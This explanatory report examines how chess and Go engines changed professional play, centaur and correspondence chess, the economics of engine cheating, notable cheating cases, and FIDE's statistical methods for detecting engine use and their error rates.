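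Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, then began to rise, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high. Better play alone can't explain this, because stronger amateurs have less tension in their games than beginners do. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals adopted a style closer to the engines' style. They also found that humans make errors more often as fights accumulate in the middle of a game, while the engines' error rate seems to stay low. Players who copy this style therefore take on positions they handle less well than engines do.

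The rise began so early that it is hard to attribute its start to AI. Cerioli and colleagues link the start to the first programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by sampling possible continuations. But these programs were far weaker than professionals, and in chess, machines did little for players who were stronger than them. Online play or a change in which players reached the big tournaments seems at least as likely a cause. Engines probably sped up the trend after 2016 but did not start it.

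### Which players gained at each stage

The chess results fit a pattern in which an engine becomes useful to players roughly as it overtakes them. Judging by Go, players also need to be able to use the engine themselves.

| Stage | Who gained most | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess computers, 1977–1989 | Western players weaker than the machines or short of human opponents | Western chess boom, better coaching |
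| PC engines, late 1990s | The best juniors | Internet, game databases |
| Engines above every human, 2000s | Top players, gradually | Internet, databases, younger rivals |
| Neural chess engines, from 2017 | No clear gain at the top | Faster games and the pandemic may hide a gain |
| Open Go engines, from 2017 | Professionals, especially younger ones | Delayed learning from AlphaGo |

The late 1990s are the hardest stage to interpret because a teenager who got a computer then could run an engine on it, search a database of master games, and find opponents and coaches online. Carlsen grew up in Norway, which had little chess history, and could use all of these. Vladimir Kramnik, whom Gaessler and Piezunka quote, listed strong sparring partners, opening books and game collections as things he had lacked as a young player in Russia. The data on elite games can't show how much engines, databases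 and online contacts each contributed.

The evidence about unequal access is stronger. In the 1980s, engines modestly widened the gap between players who could get one and players who could not, but the effect faded once both groups had them. Among players with access, weaker players gained more, though the overall spread of ratings in the West still grew. In both chess and Go, younger players gained more than older ones, so an older champion could lose ground to a teenager using the same free program.

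## What does human skill add when both sides may consult the machine?

Some chess events have let players use engines during the game. In the early events, people's choices still mattered a great deal, even though players could have copied the engines' moves.

### Advanced Chess and freestyle

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, each with a PC that ran the engine Fritz 5 and held large databases of games. Each had an hour for all his moves. Kasparov, who devised the format, called it Advanced Chess. By his own account he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. The Independent reported that in León they won two games each and drew two. Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off.

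Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, since engines of the time were best at tactics, but six games are weak evidence. If 40 percent of games are draws, a player rated 100 points above an opponent fails to win a six-game match about one time in four.

A year later Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format. The Independent described Anand as "utterly at home with computers", much more so than Karpov, but Anand was also the higher-rated player by then. According to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*, the León tournament returned to unaided chess after five years.

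Freestyle tournaments, which began online in 2005, allowed any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first one and its $10,000 prize. They had American ratings of 1685 and 1381, ordinary club level, and used three household computers. In the final they beat grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and his partner. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, were eliminated before the quarter-finals.

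Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then analysed different lines, and they compared the promising ones in two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They also knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged.

Their one win against Dobrov in the final shows how much they relied on preparation. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of online engine games and found a rare 16th move in an old correspondence game. When he played it, the pair had more time on their clock than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds. On move 23 they rejected the engines' top-rated move and chose a queen move that fitted their plan better. Fritz rated Dobrov's position slightly higher for a while, but they won.

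*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes Kasparov's explanation that the pair's skill at "coaching" their computers counteracted the grandmasters' better understanding of chess. Kasparov concluded that a good process could beat both a stronger player and a stronger machine.

Later freestyle events support him only partly. A team using Hydra hardware won the second tournament (ChessBase, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but it finished only sixth in the final. The winner was Vasik Rajlich, together with his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the main openings (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle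 Tournament*, 2007). Rajlich, who had also won the third event, was not an amateur at chess or computing. He was an International Master, one title below grandmaster, and had written the engine Rybka.

### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski and colleagues studied this question with data from all official centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017. A centaur is a human and an engine playing together as one competitor. In engine tournaments, a person selects the program, tunes its settings and builds its opening database, then delegates every move to it. The researchers identified 112 FIDE members who had entered these tournaments and also collected their conventional games, so they could compare the same people playing alone, with live advice and through a machine. The players' average rating was slightly above 1800, and their engines averaged 3155.

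Krakowski and colleagues estimated how a player's rating affected the result:

log(P(win) / P(draw)) = a + b × own rating + c × opponent's rating + controls

A matching equation covers losses, and the controls include colour, age, time limit and date. In 4,929 conventional games, b was 0.0048, so 100 extra rating points multiplied the odds of winning rather than drawing by e^0.48, or about 1.6. In 905 centaur games, b was 0.0001, indistinguishable from zero. The engine's rating made no measurable difference either, probably because nearly everyone could get a strong engine.

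Ordinary chess skill still mattered slightly in centaur games. An extra 100 rating points cut the odds of losing rather than drawing by about 9 percent, compared with 33 percent in conventional games. Higher-rated opponents were also slightly harder to beat, although the effect was only a tenth as large as in conventional chess. Krakowski and colleagues call the remaining effect of a player's own rating negligible, and a further statistical test supported them.

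A player's earlier results in centaur events predicted wins much better. Players who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. In engine tournaments, a higher score on the corresponding measure went with an 8.4-point lower chance of losing, but that estimate rests on only 122 games, most of them draws.

Past results could reflect skill with engines, but also a faster computer, more free time or anything else that makes a player win repeatedly, and the controls don't include computer speed. To avoid relying on past results, Krakowski and colleagues also counted how many different engines each player had used before. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. This fits the idea that knowing the tools helps, though keen players with good equipment may also try more engines.

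The study is best known for finding that skill with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. Centaur games showed no clear relationship. The negative relationship comes from 84 observations of engine games and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Because it compares each player with the same player at other times, it suggests that people did worse with engines in periods when their own rating was higher, not that strong players were worse with engines than weak ones.

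The winners' backgrounds are more direct evidence. Krakowski and colleagues traced 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating. Their average rating was 1994, far below grandmaster level but above the average of the whole sample, so some knowledge of chess may have helped. Strong players had also largely left by the end, and the average rating of centaur players fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014.

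Games were already becoming harder to win. Draws made up 39 percent of the conventional games, 54 percent of the centaur games and 77 percent of the engine games. Centaur players made serious mistakes about one-sixth as often as players in conventional games.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use any engine. Its world championship finals are therefore a long record of what people add as engines improve. A final usually has 17 players, who all play each other, for a total of 136 games.

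The winner of the final that began in 2009 won six of 16 games, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, but wins have since become rare.

| World final | Draws | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29th, 2015–2018 | 123 of 136 | 13 wins |
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 13 losses by one player, 4 other wins |
| 33rd, 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 | 10 wins after a player's death |
| 34th, from December 2024 | all games finished by the 2026 report (54 percent) | none |

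The figures for the 29th final come from ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, and those for the 32nd come from a tally on Chess.com, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Without the games of the player who lost 13 times, the draw rate in the 32nd final was 97 percent.

Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came because an opponent apparently entered the wrong move, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator found only one ordinary win in the 120 games between the other players. Edwards had spent thousands of hours on one game without managing to win it.

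In the next final, the only ten wins came from games left unfinished when Aleksandr Dronov, the winner of the 29th final, died suddenly (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2025). Every other game was drawn. Dronov's ten opponents in the unfinished games therefore shared the title with 8½ points each, while the six players who had already drawn with him scored 8. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) gives the figures for the current final.

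Extra computing power does not seem to prevent draws. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) said that one finalist, Tansel Turgut, had a machine that could run 256 processes at once. Turgut drew every game except the one against Dronov. Another poster expected at most one win in the whole final, caused by a player copying the engine's move incorrectly.

### Where the human contribution went

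Edwards still sees a role for people. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he denied that the best computers had simply prevailed. Although he had powerful machines, he said his new opening ideas and long manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed".

His older games support this. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he describes a game in which a well-known opening book recommended castling. Engines of the time also chose it because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but that endgame was a certain draw. Edwards looked further ahead and found a rook move that led to a winning endgame instead. He found another new move before a 2017 event, which engines had missed because it seemed at first to lose a piece.

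But Edwards thinks neural-network engines have removed most such chances. In the world final he played the Russian Sergey Osipov and tried to win by slow manoeuvring, which he considers the main hope left to humans. It took him 37 moves to get Osipov to advance a pawn one square. He believed he could force it to advance again, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw.

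A simple calculation shows why overruling a strong engine has become unattractive. Suppose a good override gains g points on average and a bad one costs l. Overriding then pays only if the player is right with a probability above

l / (g + l)

If g and l are equal, the player has to be right more than half the time. In a safely drawn position, a good override usually gains very little, while a bad one may lose the game. With g = 0.01 and l = 0.1, the player must be right more than ten times in eleven. Players can reduce l by checking their ideas with the engine first, as Edwards and the 2005 amateurs did. But a better engine also finds more of those ideas by itself, so g shrinks too.

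In chess, the evidence therefore suggests that the human contribution shifted and then nearly disappeared. Until the late 2010s, people could still win by choosing better openings, combining engines or telling them where to search. Players can still make these choices, but they now almost never win games at the top of correspondence chess, where the remaining human tasks are mostly entering moves correctly and not dropping out. This is less certain for faster centaur games, where players have less time to check anything and Krakowski and colleagues' data predate the newest engines.

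Draws can also hide differences in skill, because one player might find much better moves than another and still score almost the same. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate in many correspondence tournaments at about 98 percent. At that rate, even a player who won every decisive game would average only 0.51 points per game, equivalent to an advantage of seven rating points.

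Organisers have looked for ways to separate the players again. In November 2025 Nickel helped launch a 13-player tournament to test a tiebreak devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win counts 5–0, a draw with equal material 2–2, and a draw in which one side is ahead in material 3–1. Rutar expects White to avoid quick, lifeless draws under this system. One reader objected that players would stop sacrificing pieces, since a player who draws while behind in material scores less.

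A ban on engines would be very hard to enforce when people play from home over many months. Another experiment is to allow engines but start games from unbalanced openings, which engine tournaments already use to get more wins. A poster in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, begun by Uski, describes an ICCF event of this kind for highly rated players. If each pair played every opening twice, swapping colours, small differences in skill could decide more games. Entering an unaided engine on the same hardware would show whether the humans still add anything.

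## How much does secret advice help, and when does cheating pay?

A player who secretly consults an engine during a game can gain a great deal against an unaided opponent, sometimes from a single move, but neither player gains much when both may consult one.

### One or two moves from an engine

Keren measured how much cheating helps in games between two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500. A third copy, set to 3190, followed each game and could choose White's move a limited number of times. Keren averaged each score over a million games.

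The Elo formula converts these scores into rating points. White scored 0.515 without help, because moving first is a small advantage. The gains in the table exclude this advantage, which is worth 10 points.

| Help for White | Average score | Gain in rating points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.515 | – |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 | none |
| Up to five moves at random moments | 0.585 | 49 |
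| One well-chosen move | 0.705 | 141 |
| Up to two well-chosen moves | 0.822 | 255 |

When the weak player received advice on one move at a random point in the game, the score fell slightly, perhaps because the player didn't know how to follow the move up. At most points in a game, a better move changes little, either because the weak player would have found a decent one anyway or because later mistakes soon cancel the benefit. A few moments decide much of the result, so advice on one move at the right time raises the score almost three times as much as advice on five moves at random times.

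A human cheat would probably gain less. Keren looked at Lichess games between people rated about 1500 to see how well they used an advantage. When White had an expected score of 0.70 at move 30, the engines averaged 0.72 and the humans 0.61. Across several such comparisons, the gap averaged 0.08. Keren subtracts this from the score for one well-chosen move and gets about 0.63, a gain of roughly 80 rating points. Keren calls this estimate conservative, but the gap was wider for larger advantages, so the true score could be nearer 0.6.

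Two other differences from human cheating are reasons for caution. Keren tuned the helper on many games between these same two engines, but a human accomplice has to guess when help will matter. A weakened Stockfish also makes its mistakes partly at random, while people make theirs out of habit, tiredness or lack of time.

The effect among grandmasters is harder to predict, because Keren tested only players rated 1500. Grandmasters make fewer large mistakes, so one engine move corrects less, but they are better at using the advantage it gives them. They may not even need the move itself, since a hint that the position contains something special could be enough to make them keep looking.

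### The inspection game

Whether cheating is worthwhile also depends on the risk of detection. In the inspection game, a standard model in game theory, one side is tempted to break a rule and the other must spend resources to check. The model fits a chess player with a hidden phone, a baseball team that steals signs, or a poker player who consults software.

A cheat gains g if the organiser doesn't check and loses L if it does. The organiser loses c each time it checks and gains b if it catches a cheat. The table gives the player's payoff first and the organiser's second.

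| | Organiser checks | Organiser does not check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cheats | −L, b − c | g, 0 |
| Player plays fairly | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the organiser checks some of the time and some players cheat. If the organiser never checked, everybody would cheat, but if it always checked, nobody would cheat and the checks would waste money.

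Suppose the organiser checks with probability q. On average, cheating then brings the player

(1 − q)g − qL

which is zero when q = g/(g + L). Players cheat if the organiser checks less often than that, and play fairly if it checks more often. If a share p of players cheat, a check brings the organiser pb − c on average, which is zero when p = c/b.

With g = 1, L = 9, c = 1 and b = 50, the organiser checks 10 percent of the time and 2 percent of players cheat. If the organiser raises the penalty L to 19, the checking rate halves to 5 percent, but 2 percent of players still cheat. The harsher penalty deters players at first, but checks then catch too few cheats to justify their cost, so the organiser checks less until cheating is as tempting as before. In this model, cheating becomes rarer only if checks get cheaper or organisers care more about catching cheats. Halving the cost of a check,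 c, would reduce the cheating rate to 1 percent.

### When tougher penalties work

This result depends on the organiser cutting back its checks when cheating becomes rare. An organiser that commits to a fixed checking rate can deter players with a tougher penalty. Suppose it always checks 8 percent of players. With a penalty of L = 9, a player who cheats gains 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.2 on average. With L = 19, the average is 0.92 − 1.52 = −0.6, so a player who works this out will not cheat.

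Chess.com, the largest online chess site, has gone further in its prize events. Since September 2025 it has required every participant to run its monitoring software, Proctor. The *Fair Play Update* (2025) for November reported significantly fewer instances of cheating in these events. The model predicts this, but players may also have found ways around the software, and Chess.com has an interest in showing that it works.

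Some titled players still cheat. The *Fair Play Update* (2025) for September reports the closure of 24 titled players' accounts, mostly for cheating in ordinary games without prizes. Cheating in those games gains a player little beyond rating points, so money can't be the whole motive.

Checks may also miss cheats. If a check detects a cheat with probability r, both equilibrium rates rise:

q = g / (r(g + L)) and p = c / (rb)

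With the original numbers and r = 0.5, the organiser has to check 20 percent of the time, and 4 percent of players cheat. If r is below 10 percent, players gain by cheating even when the organiser checks everybody. A player who takes one engine move per game leaves little evidence for a statistical test to find, so r could be very low for this kind of cheating.

The penalty can affect the other numbers too. Players fight harder against severe penalties, which makes each case more expensive for the organiser. If a harsher penalty doubled c, the model would predict twice as much cheating. (The model also leaves out wrongful accusations, which can be costly for the accuser as well: ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026) reported that FIDE had suspended Vladimir Kramnik for at least a year.)

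Finally, most players may be unwilling to cheat, whatever they stood to gain. If only 1 percent would cheat, and checks are worthwhile only when at least 2 percent do, the organiser has no reason to check. That 1 percent can then cheat freely, however severe the official penalty is.

### Players who confessed

Known cases give some idea of why players cheat and how they get the chance. They are a biased sample, though, because careful cheats are less likely to get caught.

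Grandmaster Igors Rausis had little money to gain from cheating. In July 2019, aged 58, he was caught using a phone in a toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg, France, where first prize was €1,000. His rating had reached 2686, which put him among the world's top 100. According to ChessBase India (2019), he raised it by choosing weak events and playing opponents rated more than 400 points below him, gaining 0.8 points per win.

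At Rausis's level, a rating changes by 10 × (score − expected score) after each game. A gain of 0.8 points per win therefore means an expected score of 0.92. A draw would lower his rating by 4.2 points and a loss by 9.2, more than he would gain from 11 wins. He would have won most of these games without help, but an engine could protect him from the occasional mistake.

Cheating was still a bad bet if Rausis wanted the prize money. If he valued his title and career at €50,000, cheating for €1,000 made sense only if his chance of being caught was below 2 percent. He confessed to using a phone three times and to arranging the result of another game. FIDE banned him for six years and revoked his grandmaster title.

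Kirill Shevchenko, then a top-100 player, had more to gain. FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025) notes that leading grandmasters get sponsorship, appearance fees and invitations to lucrative tournaments. His opponents at the 2024 championship found his behaviour suspicious. Arbiters noticed that he kept returning to the same toilet cubicle, where they found a phone with a handwritten note that began "Do not touch!"

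Shevchenko admitted using a phone several times during his game against the Spanish grandmaster Francisco Vallejo Pons, but the first panel could not establish with certainty that he had gained an unfair advantage, according to ChessBase's *Ethics Commission sanctions Kirill Shevchenko with a ban of three years* (2025). The panel banned him for three years, with one year suspended, but let him keep his grandmaster title.

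He appealed, asking for a shorter ban and 10,500 Swiss francs towards his legal fees. FIDE's Appeal Chamber rejected both requests and also revoked the title. It held that his confession proved he had cheated, and that the rules treat an attempt as seriously as a success. But it disregarded the claim that he had hidden a second phone, because nobody had produced evidence of one.

The chamber also argued that a professional should not get the same penalty as an amateur. The inspection game partly supports this, because if a grandmaster gains twice as much from cheating as an amateur, the penalty has to be twice as large to deter him at the same checking rate.

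Go players have cheated with engines too. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association, which runs professional Go in South Korea, suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year after she admitted using an engine in an online game. Online players have far more opportunity to cheat because they don't need to smuggle a phone past an arbiter.

### The French team at the 2010 Olympiad

The cheating case against Sébastien Feller rests on phone records and an accomplice's confession, because Feller denied the charge in the formal proceedings. He played for France at the 2010 Chess Olympiad in Khanty-Mansiysk, Russia, at age 19 and won €5,000 for the best result on the fifth board.

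ChessBase's *FIDE confirms sanctions in French cheating case* (2012) reproduces much of FIDE's judgment. Cyril Marzolo, an international master, followed Feller's games online from France, analysed them with engines and texted moves to the team captain, Arnaud Hauchard. Hauchard passed them to Feller in the playing hall. Marzolo confessed and said he had done it "just for money".

According to *French cheating*, a Chess.com report, the president of the French federation said that security staff searched only for weapons or explosives, so anyone could bring in a phone. The scheme came to light by accident in France, when the federation's vice-president saw one of the messages on Marzolo's phone. He had borrowed a SIM card from her and left the phone on her table.

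Feller lost two of his nine games despite the help. Other members of the team said Hauchard had blamed the losses on early problems with the system and on Feller running short of time later in his games. Marzolo said Feller wanted to stop after one of the losses, but that Hauchard kept reminding him of their large phone bill.

ChessBase gives Feller's rating as 2649 and his performance at the Olympiad as 2708. Those 59 rating points amount to about 0.7 of a game point more than expected over nine games. Luck alone can easily produce a difference of that size, so the result doesn't show how much the engine helped, and a good score is weak evidence of cheating.

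French federation officials said that Feller and Hauchard had admitted the cheating to them but later denied it. FIDE (2012) found all three men responsible. It banned Hauchard for three years, Feller for two years and nine months, and Marzolo for 18 months, half of it suspended. Doggers reported in *Sebastien Feller Can Play Chess Again* that Feller had returned the prize money and his gold medal by the time FIDE let him play again.

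### Carlsen and Niemann

The best-known accusation of recent years has not led to any finding of in-person cheating. In September 2022, Magnus Carlsen lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup and withdrew from the tournament the next day. He later wrote that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had publicly admitted.

Niemann admitted cheating in online games when he was 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating over the board. Chess.com alleged that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, which he disputed. It found no conclusive evidence that he had cheated over the board.

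Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann return to the site but stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game. FIDE's *List of Decisions* also records that Carlsen was fined €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason.

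### What account closures count

Online platforms deal with far more cases than FIDE. Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts for fair-play violations in June 2026, including those of 18 titled players, according to its monthly update *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). It closed 163,856 in May (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026).

Lichess, a free site run by a charity, groups its figures differently. Its *End of Year Update 2025* (2025) counts 185,997 reports of cheating from users and 191,508 fair-play actions by the site, which also cover rating manipulation. Moderators closed 124,042 accounts for violations of any kind, so they closed at most that many for using an engine.

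In its *Fair Play Update* (2026) for January, Chess.com reported closing 152,000 accounts and said it had closed the accounts of 0.52 percent of active users, or about one in 190, for cheating. That percentage leaves out cheaters the site missed. If Chess.com caught half of all cheaters that month, about 1 percent of users were cheating, and if it caught a tenth, about 5 percent were.

The number of closures can also overstate the number of cheats, because one person can open several accounts. *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month*, a Chess.com analysis, found that nearly 40 percent of closed accounts were no more than two weeks old. Some probably belonged to people who had already lost an account. Chess.com gained 14.9 million new accounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The Board Report* (2026). If the share was still about 40 percent in January, the site closed roughly 1.2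 percent of new accounts within two weeks, more than twice the overall monthly share.

The totals also depend on how thoroughly a platform checks for cheating. Chess.com closed 119,000 accounts in June 2025, and its *Fair Play Update* (2025) for that month attributed the increase in closures partly to faster reviews and to rechecking old games with better methods. Closures can therefore rise while cheating falls, and some result from games played in earlier months or years.

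Chess.com may have closed some accounts by mistake. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that the site reviewed about 28,000 appeals in early 2025 and granted 0.2 percent, or roughly 56. But Chess.com decides the appeals itself, and innocent players may have no way to prove their innocence, so we can't tell from the low figure how many closures were wrong. Random, closely supervised checks on ordinary players would give a better estimate of how many people cheat.

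## How do chess authorities detect engine use, and how often could they be wrong?

FIDE looks for engine use by searching players for devices and by using a statistical program to compare their moves with an engine's choices. A search may turn up a phone, but the program can only show that someone played surprisingly well, so its results are useful only if honest players very rarely play that well.

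### Rules and searches

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations*, which took effect on 18 November 2024, define cheating as deliberately using an electronic device or any other outside source of information or advice during a game. Match-fixing and rating fraud also count as cheating. Bringing a phone into the playing hall or refusing a scan is a separate violation, so officials can penalise either without showing that the player got help.

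How thoroughly officials search depends on the event. FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) set three levels. The highest covers FIDE's world events, events with more than €100,000 in prizes, and all-play-all tournaments with an average rating of at least 2650. These events need a fair play team, with roughly one specialist for every 50 or 100 players, and a plan for random checks and checks after games. The team can use metal detectors, thermal cameras, Bluetooth scanners and non-linear scanners, which can find electronics even when switched off. At the lowest level, which covers most rated tournaments, organisers need only one kind of device from the list, and FIDE encourages random checks but does not require them. In this first phase, the measures are compulsory only at FIDE's world events and events it helps to fund.

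At the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which decided who would challenge for the world title, officials scanned players before and after every round, according to World Chess' *Chess Decided To Become An Airport*. The second scan can catch a player who picked up a device during the game.

Top-level events also send all their games for statistical screening. In 2022 Yuri Garrett, then chairman of FIDE's Fair Play Commission, said in ChessTech's *trust was yesterday* that staff would also use the statistics to decide whom to watch and possibly check, looking for players who made many more computer-like moves than their ratings suggested. Watching or checking a player requires much less certainty than convicting one, because an innocent player loses only some time and privacy.

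### When statistics are enough

FIDE also allows statistics to decide a case. It uses a z-score to measure how unusual a player's moves are. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between a result and what was expected. If it is above 5.00 in over-the-board chess, or 4.25 online, FIDE presumes that the player cheated. If the Fair Play Commission then brings a case, the player has to rebut the presumption. A z-score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence.

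These thresholds appear to be unchanged, since none of the Council decisions that FIDE (2026) lists up to 24 November amends them. The Council updated its fair play definitions and its rules on titles and finances in December 2025 (FIDE, 2025), so the wording of some terms may have changed. Chessdom's *ECU Statement on the FIDE Council decisions* (2025) records that the Council also discussed fair play measures in July 2025.

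### Kenneth Regan's three tests

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the only method FIDE has approved. It predicts how often a player with a given rating should find good moves. *Computer move?*, an explanation by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes the main steps.

First, an engine evaluates the available moves and measures how far each falls short of the best one, in pawns. The model then gives each move a credit that shrinks as this shortfall, d, grows. In a form Regan has published,

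credit = e^(−(d/s)^c)

where s and c describe the player. A low s (sensitivity) means that the player can distinguish between moves of similar quality, and a high c (consistency) means that the player rarely chooses a bad one. For a player rated 2700, s is about 0.082 and c about 0.515.

Suppose a position offers three reasonable moves: the best one, one that is 0.1 pawns worse and one that is half a pawn worse. Their credits are 1, 0.33 and 0.08. The simplest version of the model divides each credit by the total to get the probability that the player chooses that move, which gives 71, 23 and 6 percent. If only one move is good, its probability is close to 100 percent, so playing it is hardly suspicious.

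Regan then compares the predictions with the player's moves in three tests. Move-matching counts how often the player made the engine's first choice. The equal-top-value test also counts moves that the engine rates equal to its first choice, since their order is arbitrary. The average scaled difference measures how much worse the player's moves were than the engine's best moves, on average, and gives less weight to errors in positions where one side is already far ahead.

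Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the z-score for move-matching as

z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

where M is the number of matches and rᵢ is the predicted probability of a match in position i. Suppose a player faces 200 positions, and each has a 55 percent chance of a match. The model expects 110 matches, with a standard deviation of about seven.

| z-score | Matches needed out of 200 | Chance for an honest player |
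| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.50 | 128 | 1 in 160 |
| 4.25 | 140 | 1 in 94,000 |
| 5.00 | 146 | 1 in 3.5 million |

Regan's method combines the three results into one z-score. The tests use the same moves, so they partly repeat each other, and the combination has to allow for that. If the tests have equal weight and each pair has correlation ρ, the combined score is

z = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / √(3 + 6ρ)

Three scores of 3 would combine to 5.2 if the tests were independent, which is enough for a presumption of guilt in over-the-board play. If the tests had a correlation of 0.7, the combined score would be only 3.4. FIDE's regulations don't include the weights or correlations that an accused player would need to check the result.

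### From a z-score to the odds of guilt

FIDE puts the chance that an honest player exceeds 4.25 at 0.000011, or about one in 100,000. The chance that a flagged player is innocent also depends on how many players cheat, so it may be higher.

Suppose FIDE tests a million online players, 1 in 100 of them cheats, and the test flags every cheater. It would then flag 10,000 cheaters and about 11 honest players, so the odds that a flagged player is guilty would be about 900 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 cheats, the test would flag 100 cheaters and still about 11 honest players. The odds would fall to 9 to 1, meaning that about one in ten flagged players would be innocent.

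FIDE estimates the odds for online chess at about 1,000 to 1, based on the cheating rate it has observed there. It considers this enough for "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof used by the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). A cheating rate of 1 in 100 is plausible online, since Chess.com closes the accounts of about 1 in 190 active users in a month.

But no test flags every cheat. If this one caught a tenth of them, the odds that a flagged player had cheated would be about 90 to 1 if 1 in 100 players cheats, and slightly worse than even if 1 in 10,000 does. So a threshold that very rarely flags honest players can still give weak evidence if cheating is rare and the test misses most of it.

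Cheating is presumably rarer over the board, so FIDE needs a higher threshold there to reach the same odds of guilt. At 5.00 the test flags about one honest player in 3.5 million. If 1 in 10,000 players cheats and the test catches them all, the odds that a flagged player is guilty are about 350 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 at the lower threshold. FIDE says the two thresholds are similarly placed, given the different rates of cheating. Odds of 1,000 to 1 at 5.00 would require about one cheat in 3,500 players, or a higher rate if the test misses some cheats.

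A z-score just above 2.50, the lowest threshold, is very weak evidence by itself, since on average one in 160 honest players will exceed it in a tournament. Such a score can still help if officials have found a phone, because few honest players will have both a phone and an unusually high score. However, the other evidence has to be independent of the score. If an opponent complained because the moves looked too good, the complaint and the z-score are largely the same evidence, and counting both makes the case look stronger than it is.

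### Screening many players

The more players FIDE tests, the more likely it is to flag an innocent player. Among 100,000 honest performances, the chance of at least one false flag is about two in three at a threshold of 4.25 and about 3 percent at 5.00.

There can also be many more tests than players, because FIDE allows a test to cover a single game, a series of games or several tournaments. If investigators examine many stretches of a player's career and report only the most suspicious one, the usual false-flag rate no longer applies. Turk and Polson note that Regan himself warns about this problem, called the look-elsewhere effect.

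All these calculations also assume that the model predicts honest play correctly. A teenager who has improved faster than their rating will match the engine more often than the model predicts. In the example with 200 positions, matching 3.5 percentage points more often would raise the average z-score from 0 to 1. The chance of exceeding 5.00 by luck would then rise from one in 3.5 million to about one in 32,000, and the chance of exceeding 4.25 would rise from one in 94,000 to about one in 1,700.

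Legal preparation can have a similar effect, since a player who has memorised an engine's moves will match the engine. Testers can leave out the opening moves, but they may not know where the player's preparation ended. In the third game of the 2026 title match, Gukesh knew his first 15 moves. If a player made five prepared moves after the tester's cutoff in each of seven games, and all of them were the engine's first choice, the player would have about 16 more matches than expected and the z-score would rise by more than 2. That is close to a worst case, because prepared moves are often not the engine's first choice.

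A test on old games suggests that such errors are a real problem. Oxera reports that Barnes and Hernandez-Castro applied Regan's approach to 120,000 games from before 2005 and found at least 92 suspicious players. Oxera considers engine cheating nearly impossible in that period. That is reasonable for most of the period but too strong for its last few years, when a good PC program could already trouble a grandmaster. At the threshold of 4.5 that Oxera describes, chance alone would produce about one false flag in 120,000 games. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro may have used a looser definition of suspicious or a cruder version of the method, so their result doesn't give an error rate for FIDE's current system, but it does suggest that the theoretical error rates are too low.

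### What a newer test can and cannot detect

Regan's z-score adds up the results from all positions, regardless of their order. Turk and Polson propose a test that also uses the order and how a player's accuracy changes with the difficulty of the positions.

Their test keeps a running score for each player, starting at 1. After an ordinary game, the score typically falls to about 0.64 of its previous value. After a game so unusual that an honest player would produce one like it only once in a hundred games, the score is multiplied by about 4.5. For an honest player these factors average at most 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, even if officials check it after every game. Regan's test has no such protection against repeated checks.

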